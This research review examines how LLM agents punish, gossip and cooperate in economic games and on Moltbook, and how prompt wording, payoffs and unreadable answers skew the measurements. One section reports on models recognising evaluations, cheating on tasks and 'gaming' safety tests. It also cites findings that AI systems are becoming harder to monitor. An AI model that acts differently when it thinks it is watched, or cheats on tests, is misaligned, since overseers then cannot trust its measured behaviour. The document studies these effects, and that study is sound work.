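Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied communities with no authority that could impose a ban, where agents can only describe each other's conduct and decide whom to help. As in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*, and agents switch roles every round. No pair meets twice. After the donor decides, the recipient publishes a message about the decision in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read all past messages.

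The prompt tells each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff, and values a unit in the next round at *γ* units now, with *γ* set at 0.99. A donor who gives loses *c* at once. If its good reputation brings it help in the next round, it receives *b*, which is worth *γb* now. Giving therefore pays when

*γb* ≥ *c*,

as long as agents refuse to help known defectors. Without messages, later partners cannot know what the donor did, so a selfish agent has no reason to give.

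Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models, with and without messages. The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
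| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

The increase is large for every model, although the three lowest figures with messages have standard errors of 16 to 24 points. Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models. When the game had a known last round, so that giving no longer benefited the giver, these four mostly refused to give even with messages, while some of the others kept giving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives and are not uncooperative by nature. This qualifies the finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

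In the version with messages, donors read in the prompt that the recipient will publish a permanent message about them. This warning may account for part of the increase, because an agent might give in response to it before reading any gossip. Recipients also have to publish something and choose only the tone and the words, so the experiment can't measure how willing agents are to speak out. After a defection, the reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while the other four models mostly used a neutral tone. Three of those four still gave at least 94 percent of the time, so a plain statement that a donor gave nothing may be enough to sustain cooperation.

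In another test, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave and never posted. The others helped it less as its defections accumulated. They kept more for themselves by refusing, and the silent defector would not criticize them for it. A harder test used two attackers that never gave, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

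### How these sanctions differ from fines

Unlike fines, most of the sanctions in these two experiments cost the agent nothing, and often a different agent or program carries out the penalty:

| Act | Cost to the agent | Who carries out the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in a public-goods game | Tokens | The punisher |
| Report under the naive rule | None | The platform |
| Report under Backfire | A ban if the check rejects it | The platform |
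| Critical message | None, and some message is compulsory | Later donors |
| Refusal to help a defector | None, and it saves the cost of helping | The agent that refuses |

Paying to fine another player shows that an agent gives the penalty at least some weight against its own earnings, while a free report shows only that the agent chose reporting over doing nothing. If the prompt calls reporting a responsibility, the agent may just be following instructions.

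In the marketing setting, a selfish agent has a reason to report every other agent, even those that have broken no rule, because a ban leaves more votes for the agents that remain. The 16 agents share at most 64 votes a round, or 4 each on average, and one ban raises that average to about 4.3.

Free reporting also removes the second-order dilemma. Yet the chatbots rarely reported violations until the prompt reminded them, so things other than cost can also keep agents from punishing. It is unclear whether an agent that reports a rival would be willing to impose the ban itself, as the elected managers had to impose their fines. Charging a small fee for each report would make reporting more like costly punishment and show how many reports agents still thought worth making.

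### Gossip and complaints on Moltbook

In both experiments, the prompt lists the sanction as an available action. On Moltbook, which has no such game, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities much like Reddit's, and people are only supposed to watch.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook's first seven weeks with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. The researchers defined gossip as talk that evaluates an absent third party, and had Claude Sonnet 5 apply this definition to 1,500 random posts from each platform. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.74 between the model and one human coder, 0.44 between the model and a second, and 0.53 between the two coders.

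More than half of the Moltbook sample consisted of automated posts for creating crypto tokens, so the researchers also calculated the rates without them:

| | PTT | Moltbook, all posts | Moltbook, without token posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gossip | 35.4% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Excluding gossip about human celebrities | 13.8% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The agents gossiped less than people by either count, but the size of the gap depends on which human forum they are compared with. The PTT posts span 20 years and come from six busy boards, where gossip rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent. About 65 percent of the agents' gossip concerned other agents and 22 percent concerned their own human operators, though these shares come from only 37 posts. On PTT, 61 percent of the gossip concerned celebrities and politicians.

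Not all of this gossip was a sanction, and some of the sanctions were positive. Among the randomly drawn Moltbook episodes with a clear direction, 20 were negative and 10 were positive. Hua and colleagues did not measure whether the targets lost votes, readers or anything else.

Someone disputed the original judgment in 65 percent of PTT threads, but in 21 percent of the Moltbook threads that had a relevant reply (13 of 61). An unfair accusation might therefore go unanswered more often among agents. After the researchers corrected for coding errors that human coders had found, PTT threads were still an estimated 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely to contain a challenge, though some of the margins of error included no difference between the two sites.

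Agents also complained about the token posts. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389 of them on 9 February alone, or 96 percent of that day's posts. In communities unrelated to tokens, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the flood (34 percent) were complaints. Half of the unaffected communities that mentioned the flood also complained about it, which resembles third-party disapproval. There were almost 600,000 token posts in the month, so complaints were rare, even allowing for the many token posts in communities devoted to tokens.

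Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that warnings were more common in replies to posts containing instructions than in replies to other posts. They counted a post as containing instructions if it used words like "run" or "must", and a reply as a warning if it used words like "unsafe" or "risky". A friendly discussion of computer security could easily contain all four words, so the result is weak evidence that agents were enforcing a norm.

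### Who decides what a Moltbook agent says

These observations show that critical posts occur even when no experimenter has given agents the option to fine others or reminded them to report. They also show how small a share of agents' activity such posts are, which can't be measured in a game with a punishment stage in every round. But the observations are poor evidence of what a model would do by itself, because people configure the agents and sometimes write the posts.

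Li (2026) tried to separate human from automated posting by its timing in *The Moltbook Illusion*. The software that runs most of these agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person has intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also cites an investigation that found a security flaw that let people post directly as any agent.

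An agent that posts on a perfect schedule still follows its operator's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, since operators decide what they believe and which topics they take up. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes one set of instructions for an agent to avoid strong opinions, ignore provocative posts and disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent with these instructions would rarely criticise anyone, whatever its underlying model tends to do, while an agent configured to fight spam would complain constantly.

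Researchers could separate the two influences if they knew each agent's instructions and model, but the public data rarely include either. Hua and colleagues found that the field for an agent's software framework was empty for all 171,700 accounts in their data. In their coded threads, 230 accounts had a profile text, and only 8 of those accounts named the model they ran on.

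## How far punishment rates depend on the test

On Moltbook, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's behavior comes from its operator's instructions or its own tendencies. In a laboratory game, the experimenter writes every word the model reads, so she can change the words one at a time and measure the effect on the punishment rate. A model that fines less often when each fine uses more of its points is responding to the game. But the rate should not depend on whether "keep your points" is listed before or after "punish." If swapping those two lines lowers the rate from 60 percent to 20, the rate reflects the prompt more than the model's own tendencies.

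### Rewording the same game

In August 2026 Bin Tareaf put twelve open-weight models through changes of both kinds, one change at a time:

| Kind of change | Examples | Comparisons in which behaviour shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Form (the same information, presented differently) | Swapping the order of two actions, describing an agent's character in a table, telling the history as a story | 8 of 71 |
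| Content (different information or instructions) | A selfish or generous character, moral names for the actions, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a shorter memory | 56 of 111 |

These comparisons measured how often agents cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, how much they gave in a public-goods game, and whether a group settled on one name from a list of ten. They show how easily these models' social behaviour shifts, but none measured punishment, so we don't know whether fines would shift as often.

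Both shares are rough estimates. Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which the outcome never varied, such as when a model gave all its tokens in every run of both versions. These cases are evidence of stability, so the true share of shifts is probably lower. But each altered version of these games had only ten runs per model, so smaller shifts could easily have gone unnoticed.

Most changes to a prompt's format had little effect, but a few had very large ones. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85 to about 27 percent, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Groups of Phi-3 agents agreed on a shared name in 90 percent of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description. These results make it more worrying that punishing was always Option A in Li and Shirado's one-shot games.

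One change of content, a request to reason step by step, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. Many researchers would consider that request a neutral part of the method, as they would the request to rate feelings, which raised punishment in the third-party game. A result of zero can also depend on the prompt. Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on a name under the original prompt but always did once the prompt made them selfish, so the two Qwen3 models that never fined anyone might issue fines under a different prompt.

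Averaging over several models can also hide the effect of wording. Teo introduced the public-goods game in neutral, cooperative or competitive terms, and the choice made no significant difference to contributions on average. But the smaller Qwen 2.5 models gave more under the competitive introduction than under the cooperative one, while the larger models gave less when the prompt described the other players as rivals.

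Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which choice is most profitable, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the scale of the payoffs changed cooperation in games between 12,000 pairs of agents. The size of the effect depended on the model and the language of the prompt. A fine that costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target may therefore produce a different punishment rate from one that costs 10 and removes 30.

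### Paying a model to refuse

Training text includes many accounts of these experiments, so a model might repeat a published result without considering the game's payoffs. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve textbook solutions to well-known games rather than working them out. In the ultimatum game, a model could have learned either the selfish solution of accepting any offer above zero or the finding that people often refuse offers below about 30 percent, so its answers to the standard game are hard to interpret.

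Bin Tareaf dealt with this by changing what a responder gets for refusing. The players divide 100 points, and a responder who refuses gets nothing in the standard version but 40 points in the altered one. In the altered version, a model that follows the payoffs will refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it, while a model that copies people will refuse only offers below about a third of the total. The two differ only on offers between roughly 30 and 40. If the offer is 37, for instance, refusing earns 3 more points, but a model that copies people would accept.

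At first, each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of the nine models never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both versions of the game. One of the twelve models, a small one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, switched from refusing to accepting at the right point. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was the only reasoning model in the group, so it is too early to credit reasoning training in general.

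Other models responded in very different ways. The table gives the highest offer that each typically refused:

| Model | When refusal pays nothing | When refusal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | No clear limit | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted every offer | Accepted every offer |

Qwen2.5-14B became more willing to accept low offers when refusing them became profitable. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B set a minimum acceptable offer only when the payoffs changed. That minimum was close to the human one, so the model lost 7 points by accepting offers of 33 and 3 points by accepting offers of 37. Bin Tareaf regards this minimum as memorised, although a model making a rough estimate might also stop at 30.

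The count of one in twelve may be slightly too strict. Bin Tareaf says that Qwen2.5-7B moved only part of the way, but a model loses nothing by refusing 40 points when refusing also earns it 40. We can't tell from the limit alone how consistently it refused smaller offers.

Average punishment rates can mislead. In the standard game, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B refused nearly every offer, including equal splits. Someone who saw only their refusal rates might mistake them for strict enforcers of fairness. In the altered game, a model that follows the payoffs refuses six of the nine fixed offers (leaving aside the tie at 40), the same rate as a model that refuses two thirds of offers at random.

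The altered game tests whether a model's choices depend on the payoffs at all, which they must do before anyone can interpret a fine as a sacrifice. It does not measure willingness to punish, because refusing a low offer now earns more than accepting it. A similar test for the public-goods game could make each "fine" add three tokens to the target's earnings. A model that still fined free riders would be repeating the usual pattern of play instead of responding to the payoffs.

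Asking models whether they know an experiment is a poor guide to how they will play it. Bin Tareaf had models try to name each game from its instructions, and their success did not predict how they played.

### The options on offer

The list of available actions sets a baseline for the punishment rate. A model that ignored the game and answered at random would punish half the time if it could only punish or do nothing, and a third of the time if it could also reward. If it had to write a number from 0 to 10 beside each member's name, as in Teo's game, it would fine each member 91 percent of the time, because ten of the eleven numbers are above zero. Real models don't answer at random, but careless answers still push the rate towards a baseline that differs between designs.

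The option to reward also gives a model a second way to use its tokens, which may partly explain why agents in the game with two institutions punished so little compared with how much they rewarded. An experimenter could test this by removing the option to reward and keeping everything else the same.

A separate budget for sanctions can raise the punishment rate in two ways. First, a model may treat the budget as meant for spending, even if agents keep whatever they do not spend, as they did in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Second, the budget can let generous players spend more on fines. In the standard four-player game, a player who contributes all 20 tokens while the others contribute nothing gets back only 8, and each free rider ends up with 28. If fines have to come out of that round's earnings, she can spend at most 8 tokens on them. With a separate budget of 20, she could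 spend 20.

An experimenter could measure how much the name "sanctions budget" alone affects punishment rates by giving every agent 40 tokens and capping its contribution and its fines at 20 each. Only some of the prompts would describe half the tokens as a sanctions budget. If unspent tokens expired at the end of the round, punishment would cost nothing, and the rate would no longer measure costly punishment.

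### Unreadable answers

A program has to turn each reply into a move, and some replies don't fit the required format. Teo's program recorded a fine of zero whenever it found no number in a reply. Teo therefore treats the measured level of punishment as a lower bound, but the appendix on punishment does not include the number of unreadable replies.

If a program counts unreadable answers as no punishment, a model that punishes in a share *p* of its readable answers has a recorded rate of *p*(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of all its answers that are unreadable. Two models that both punish in 60 percent of their readable answers would have recorded rates of 57 and 42 percent if 5 percent of one model's answers and 30 percent of the other's were unreadable. Small models tend to make more formatting errors, so an apparent effect of model size on punishment could come from how the program counts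 unreadable answers.

Teo argues that the errors matter less for the relationship between contributions and fines. This is true if they occur equally often whatever the target gave, because the false zeros then flatten the slope without changing its direction. But a model might write long explanations, which are harder for a program to read, mainly when it objects to a free rider. The lost answers would then be mostly fines on free riders, and the remaining ones could make the model look harsher towards contributors than it was.

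Refusals to play raise the same problem. GPT-3.5 initially declined most of the prompts in the third-party game, and recording those refusals as zeros would have made it look lenient. Researchers can avoid these errors by asking again after an unreadable reply, excluding replies that are still unreadable, and reporting how many they excluded. They can also calculate the rate twice, first counting all the missing answers as fines and then counting none of them as fines. If 20 percent of a model's answers are unreadable and it punishes in 60 percent of the rest, the two rates are 68 and 48 percent.

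### How many runs a study needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a change of wording raises a punishment rate from 60 to 70 percent. She accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (the 5 percent level), and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 percent power). The number of independent decisions she needs under each wording is

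*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the two rates and *m* is their average. With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.65, this comes to about 356.

Decisions within one run are not independent. If four agents each decide once per round for ten rounds, the run yields 40 decisions, but they all concern the same group. A persistent free rider can draw fines from everyone, while a group that contributes fully may never see one. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike decisions from the same run are, from 0 if they are no more alike than decisions from different runs to 1 if they are all identical. With *k* decisions per run, the required number grows by a factor of

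1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

For *k* = 40 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 20.5. The experimenter needs about 7,300 decisions, or 183 runs, under each wording.

| Correlation within runs | Runs needed under each wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 183 |
| 1 | 356 |

The correlation *ρ* depends on the model and the game, and a small pilot can estimate it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most of their models five times, and Bin Tareaf ran 30 games per model with the original prompt of each repeated game. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten runs contain about as much information as 20 independent decisions. A study of that size would reliably detect a rise from 60 percent only if the new rate reached about 96 percent.

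One-shot tests avoid the correlation within groups because the experimenter can start afresh for every decision. With 100 trials per model, as in Li and Shirado's games, a rate of 60 percent would have to rise to about 78 percent for the same chance of detection.

Running more trials cannot make up for testing only one wording. Suppose a model's punishment rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. A thousand trials of one wording measure the rate for that wording to within about 3 points, but the model's average over all such wordings could still be 30 points away. Splitting the thousand trials evenly among ten wordings reduces that margin to roughly 10 points.

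### Models that recognise a test

A public-goods game with tokens and numbered players looks like an experiment, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently than it would in real use. Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make oversight possible. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

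A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

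Experiments that tell a model it is being tested give mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls these results tentative, but they suggest that two successive versions of a model can react very differently.

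Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents about the evaluation made no significant difference unless the agents were also told what it measured. Giving them the correct objective and giving them an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The sentence about a benchmark of agent behaviour also hints at an objective, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2.

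Both experiments concern safety or cheating, where a model can often guess which behaviour the tester hopes to see. The desired behaviour in a punishment game is less obvious. A model might fine free riders more if it guesses that the game tests fairness, fine them less if it guesses kindness, and never fine anyone in the last round if it guesses economic reasoning. An experimenter could add a sentence to the prompt naming each of these purposes in turn. If the punishment rate changed a lot, the rate under the original prompt would depend on the model's guess about the purpose.

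Removing every sign of an evaluation from a prompt could also remove the model's reason to value its points. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that experimenters rely on a model's willingness to act as if points mattered. That willingness may come from a preference, learned in training, for high scores on tasks that resemble evaluations. Perrault and Wilder's own agents earn credits by completing tasks, pay 10 credits a round for their computing, and face shutdown if their balance falls below zero. These stakes are higher than in a token game, but they are still fictional, and the model still has to act as if they mattered.

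### Older models and current ones

Models' ability to recognize tests also makes it harder to apply older results to current models. Many of the punishment experiments used Qwen or DeepSeek models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. A Qwen model from 2024 probably recognized the game as a test less often than its successors do.

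Researchers cannot assume that a trend among small models continues in large ones. In Bin Tareaf's public-goods game without fines, larger Qwen3 models contributed less in the last round, while larger Qwen2.5 models contributed more. Cooperation did not change steadily across versions either. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

Testing a current model directly solves only part of the problem. Perrault and Wilder conclude from their experiments with leading models that dispositions to cooperate are not yet stable, since describing the task or the agent's role differently can change behaviour dramatically. They expect any one set of results to have limited use in predicting behaviour in new settings. The same may well be true of punishment.

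### Patterns that survive rewording

Some results from these games held when the prompt changed. In 63 of Bin Tareaf's 71 comparisons, a change of form had no detectable effect. Some broad patterns also held under far larger changes. Teo ran the public-goods game without fines in 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. None matched the decline in people's contributions, which was 0.91 tokens a round in the comparison data. In Bin Tareaf's audit, ten models showed no decline under the original prompt, and no change of form produced one in any of them.

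The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini in the game with two institutions persisted across changes to the price of fines, the endowment and the story in the prompt. The direction of a difference is often more stable than the exact rates. An experimenter may have good evidence that one model joins a sanctioning institution more readily than another, but little idea what share of free riders either would fine on a real platform.

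Bin Tareaf calls a finding robust only if its direction holds in at least 80 percent of the altered versions, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change. The only finding that passed was that groups of agents settle on a shared name. The drop in contributions when agents could fine each other remained in the lowest category, exploratory.

Even the finding that passed was first explained incorrectly. Groups of six models had seemed to agree at once, by recalling an answer instead of negotiating, because every agent read the ten names in the same order and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name on the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with a random name, five of these models still reached agreement, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions, up from 50. A stable pattern of fines could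 have a similar cause, for instance if every agent tended to fine the member listed first in the prompt.

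## What motive a punishment reveals

Suppose a model fines free riders 60 percent of the time, however an experimenter words the game. Different motives could produce that rate, and each would lead the model to act differently once the situation changed. There are five main explanations:

- Deterrence: the model fines a player so that this player, or others who learn of the fine, will behave better later.
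- Retribution: the model values a loss to someone who has done wrong, because of the wrong.
- Spite: the model values another player's loss for itself, whatever that player has done.
- Misunderstanding: the model has not grasped what the fine costs or what it does.
- Imitation: the model repeats what people did in published experiments, or plays a role that the prompt assigned.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "spite" more broadly. It defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. That definition includes retribution, but separate names are more useful in punishment games, because a spiteful player also harms the cooperators whom a retributive player would spare.

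### What each explanation predicts

A player can weigh deterrence, retribution and spite against the cost of a fine. Let *c* be the cost to the punisher, *L* the target's loss, and *F* the value the punisher expects from better behaviour later. The player punishes when

*F* + (*s* + *rw*)*L* > *c*,

where *s* is the weight she puts on anyone's loss, *r* is the extra weight she puts on a wrongdoer's loss, and *w* is 1 if the target did wrong and 0 otherwise. At the usual price of one token for every three removed, a player with nothing to gain later fines a wrongdoer only if *s* + *r* is above 1/3. Misunderstanding and imitation don't fit the formula, because a model that punishes for either reason is not weighing these quantities.

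| | Last round | Nobody learns of the fine | Cost rises | Target cooperated | "Fine" adds to target's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Stops | Stops | Falls | No fines | Stops |
| Retribution | Continues | Continues | Falls | No fines | Stops |
| Spite | Continues | Continues | Falls | Continues | Stops |
| Misunderstanding | No consistent change | No consistent change | Little change, or even a rise | May continue | Continues |
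| Imitation | As in the source or role | As in the source or role | As in the source or role | As in the source or role | Probably continues |

A secret fine differs from an anonymous one in that the target never learns of it. The students in Zurich did not know who had fined them, but they saw the loss and could react to it. To keep a fine secret, the program could deduct the tokens after the game without telling the target. No punisher in the experiments described so far was told that its fine would go unnoticed.

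Raising the cost of fining mainly shows whether the model takes that cost into account. It does little to distinguish deterrence, retribution and spite, since all three predict fewer fines when fining costs more.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to test because it predicts any behavior the model has read about. People in Zurich fined free riders even in the final round, so a model that copied them would look retributive. An experimenter could present the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story, or remove any assigned persona, and see whether the model still punishes in the same way.

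Imitation and motive may also overlap. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe language models as learning to simulate many characters from text. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a fine could express the assistant character's attitude to cheats. If that character were vengeful in every situation, calling its vengefulness imitation would make little practical difference.

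### What the experiments rule out

The 60-trial game of Liu and colleagues rules out the most explanations for punishment. Its encounters were one-off, so the observer had nothing to gain from deterrence. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini nearly always left equal splits unpunished, which counts against spite, because a spiteful player would have taken away the 15 points when punishment was free. o3-mini also punished less as the price rose, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the game.

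That leaves retribution and imitation. DeepSeek-V3 gave up 9 points to remove 20 from a wrongdoer, so if its motive was retribution, it put a weight of at least 0.45 on the wrongdoer's loss. Imitation is also possible, because the prompt told the models to be a particular human participant and hinted at which split was fair. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may default to a learned rule of punishing unfairness. GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to give up more points to do so. No motive in the formula predicts this, so misunderstanding or copying from the sample answer is a more likely explanation.

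The one-shot games of Li and Shirado rule out far fewer motives, because they left future interaction uncertain, kept the price of punishing fixed and never included a cooperative target. However, GPT-4o punished far more often as an observer than as a victim, even though the fine was the same. This counts against general spite, which alone would predict similar rates in both roles, unless the cost mattered more to a victim with fewer points left.

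In repeated public-goods games, the player who contributes least also earns most, so a player who dislikes being behind would fine the same people as one who objects to free riding. An experimenter could separate the two motives by giving one contributor a large bonus. An envious player would then fine that contributor, while a player who objects to free riding would still fine the free rider.

Some of the Qwen 2.5 models that Teo tested fined high contributors more than low contributors. A player motivated by retribution, envy or a wish to deter free riding would do the opposite, and a generally spiteful player would have no reason to single out high contributors. Teo calls this targeting reflexive because it appeared before the players had any history. Misunderstanding, such as writing larger fines beside larger contributions, is the most plausible of the five explanations.

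In Liu, Shang and colleagues' games with newer models, agents imposed slightly more fines when told that they would not meet the others again. If the fines were meant to deter, there should have been fewer. The increase is weak evidence against deterrence as the motive, because the agents still had several rounds together in which a fine could benefit the agent that imposed it.

In the game with two institutions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that every model rewarded more than it punished. A generally spiteful agent would not pay to benefit others without expecting something in return. Experiments that assigned agents a punishing strategy or a high vengefulness score can't distinguish between motives for punishment, since playing the assigned role would be enough to produce the fines.

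The last round offers the simplest test of deterrence, but the repeated-game studies used it to measure contributions, not fines. In Affonso's related study of a prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 0.3 percent after its partner had defected. Defecting in that game also earns more points and protects against further exploitation, so this apparently harsh punishment is not evidence of retribution. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern, cooperating 14.3 percent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 percent after defection, which neither deterrence nor retribution predicts.

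### Measuring spite directly

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, come closest to measuring spite itself. They had eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, choose how many points they and another model would receive. Each model chose once, then could change its answer after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other had supposedly chosen. One version offered these options:

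| Option | The model gets | The other gets | The model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that maximises only its own points chooses A. Choosing B gives up 1 point to take 6 from the other model, which makes sense only if each point the other loses is worth more than 1/6 of a point of its own. D is the best choice only if that weight exceeds 3/4. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised the other model, even when this lowered its own score.

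D also gives the largest lead, so a model that only wanted to win would choose it too. The prompts encouraged this reading because they described a 100-point evaluation and announced who was ahead. Another version is more informative. In it, B gives the model 4 points and the other player 2, while C gives them 1 and −1. The lead is 2 points either way, so a model that only wants to win has no reason to give up 3 points by choosing C, but a spiteful one might. However, Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarise the choices as averaged scores, so it is hard to tell how often models made this sacrifice.

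They also print an exchange in which a Qwen3 model saw an aggressive move and then gave up four points to lower the other player's score. Either retribution or spite would explain that choice. A clearer test would leave out any mention of an evaluation, keep the lead constant, and compare the model's choices after generous and hostile moves.

### What stated reasons and feelings add

Models often explain their punishments, but they may only be restating the prompt. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 played an assigned character who paid $5 to punish a player for keeping $18 of $30. The model attributed the decision to its "high moral identity" and a wish to uphold fairness. A model merely playing a fair-minded person would give the same explanation as one that valued fairness.

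Stated reasons can also influence how researchers classify identical behaviour. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that Mistral Small and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reliably chose option B in the constant-lead version, where it left them 1 point worse off and the other model 5 points worse off. Both justified the choice in ethical terms. The researchers call Mistral cooperative, but suggest that Claude's ethical language may mask competition.

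People's explanations of why they punish are unreliable too. A review quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that people who take revenge often say they wanted to deter further harm, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to how bad the offence was than to what would prevent another.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared what a model reports about motives with its internal state. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, read about a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud and rated the doctor's possible motives. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect each motive. They put the ratings and the probe readings on a common scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state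 an opposing one. These are the results when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic:

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model's ratings overstated good motives relative to the internal readings, but did not reliably understate bad ones. If models describe their own motives in the same way, they would often mention fairness or duty whatever had led them to punish. But the experiment gives no evidence that a model detects malice internally and then hides it. It also tested only one small model's view of someone else's motives. Applying the same method to a model about to fine a free rider would be more relevant, though finding an idea in a model's internal state does not prove that the idea caused the decision.

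Reports of feelings have similar limits. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, asking agents about their feelings increased punishment. This result could still reflect a mere association inherited from training text, although they argue that it rules this out. Stories in which someone gets angry and then punishes are common, and asking about feelings could increase punishment by triggering that association.

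They also found that as punishment became more expensive, the link from unfairness through reported feelings to punishment grew stronger in o3-mini and weaker in people. They interpret this as emotion overcoming cost. But the statistical link could also have strengthened without any change in the role of emotion, because o3-mini's decisions varied more at high prices. When punishment was free, it punished nearly every unequal split, which left little variation for feelings to explain.

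Reported feelings don't always match behaviour either. Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire about envy, and GPT-5 mini's ratings were the highest, averaging between 6.27 and 6.73 out of 7 depending on the rival. But in the points game, they describe GPT-5 mini as balancing its own gains against its relative position, and they describe Llama 4 Maverick as the destructive player. Stated reasons and feelings can suggest an explanation to test, but only changing the game can show whether the model's choices follow it.

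### Why spite could make conflicts worse

The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned with future AI systems that might bargain with or threaten one another. Suppose two systems can settle a dispute with 50 units each, or fight and end up with 40 and 10. A system that cares only about its own share settles, because even the winner of a fight would end up with 10 units less. But if the likely winner also values each unit the other loses at more than a quarter of a unit, it prefers to fight, because the other would lose 40. A vengeful system would value the other's losses in this way whenever it believed the other had wronged it.

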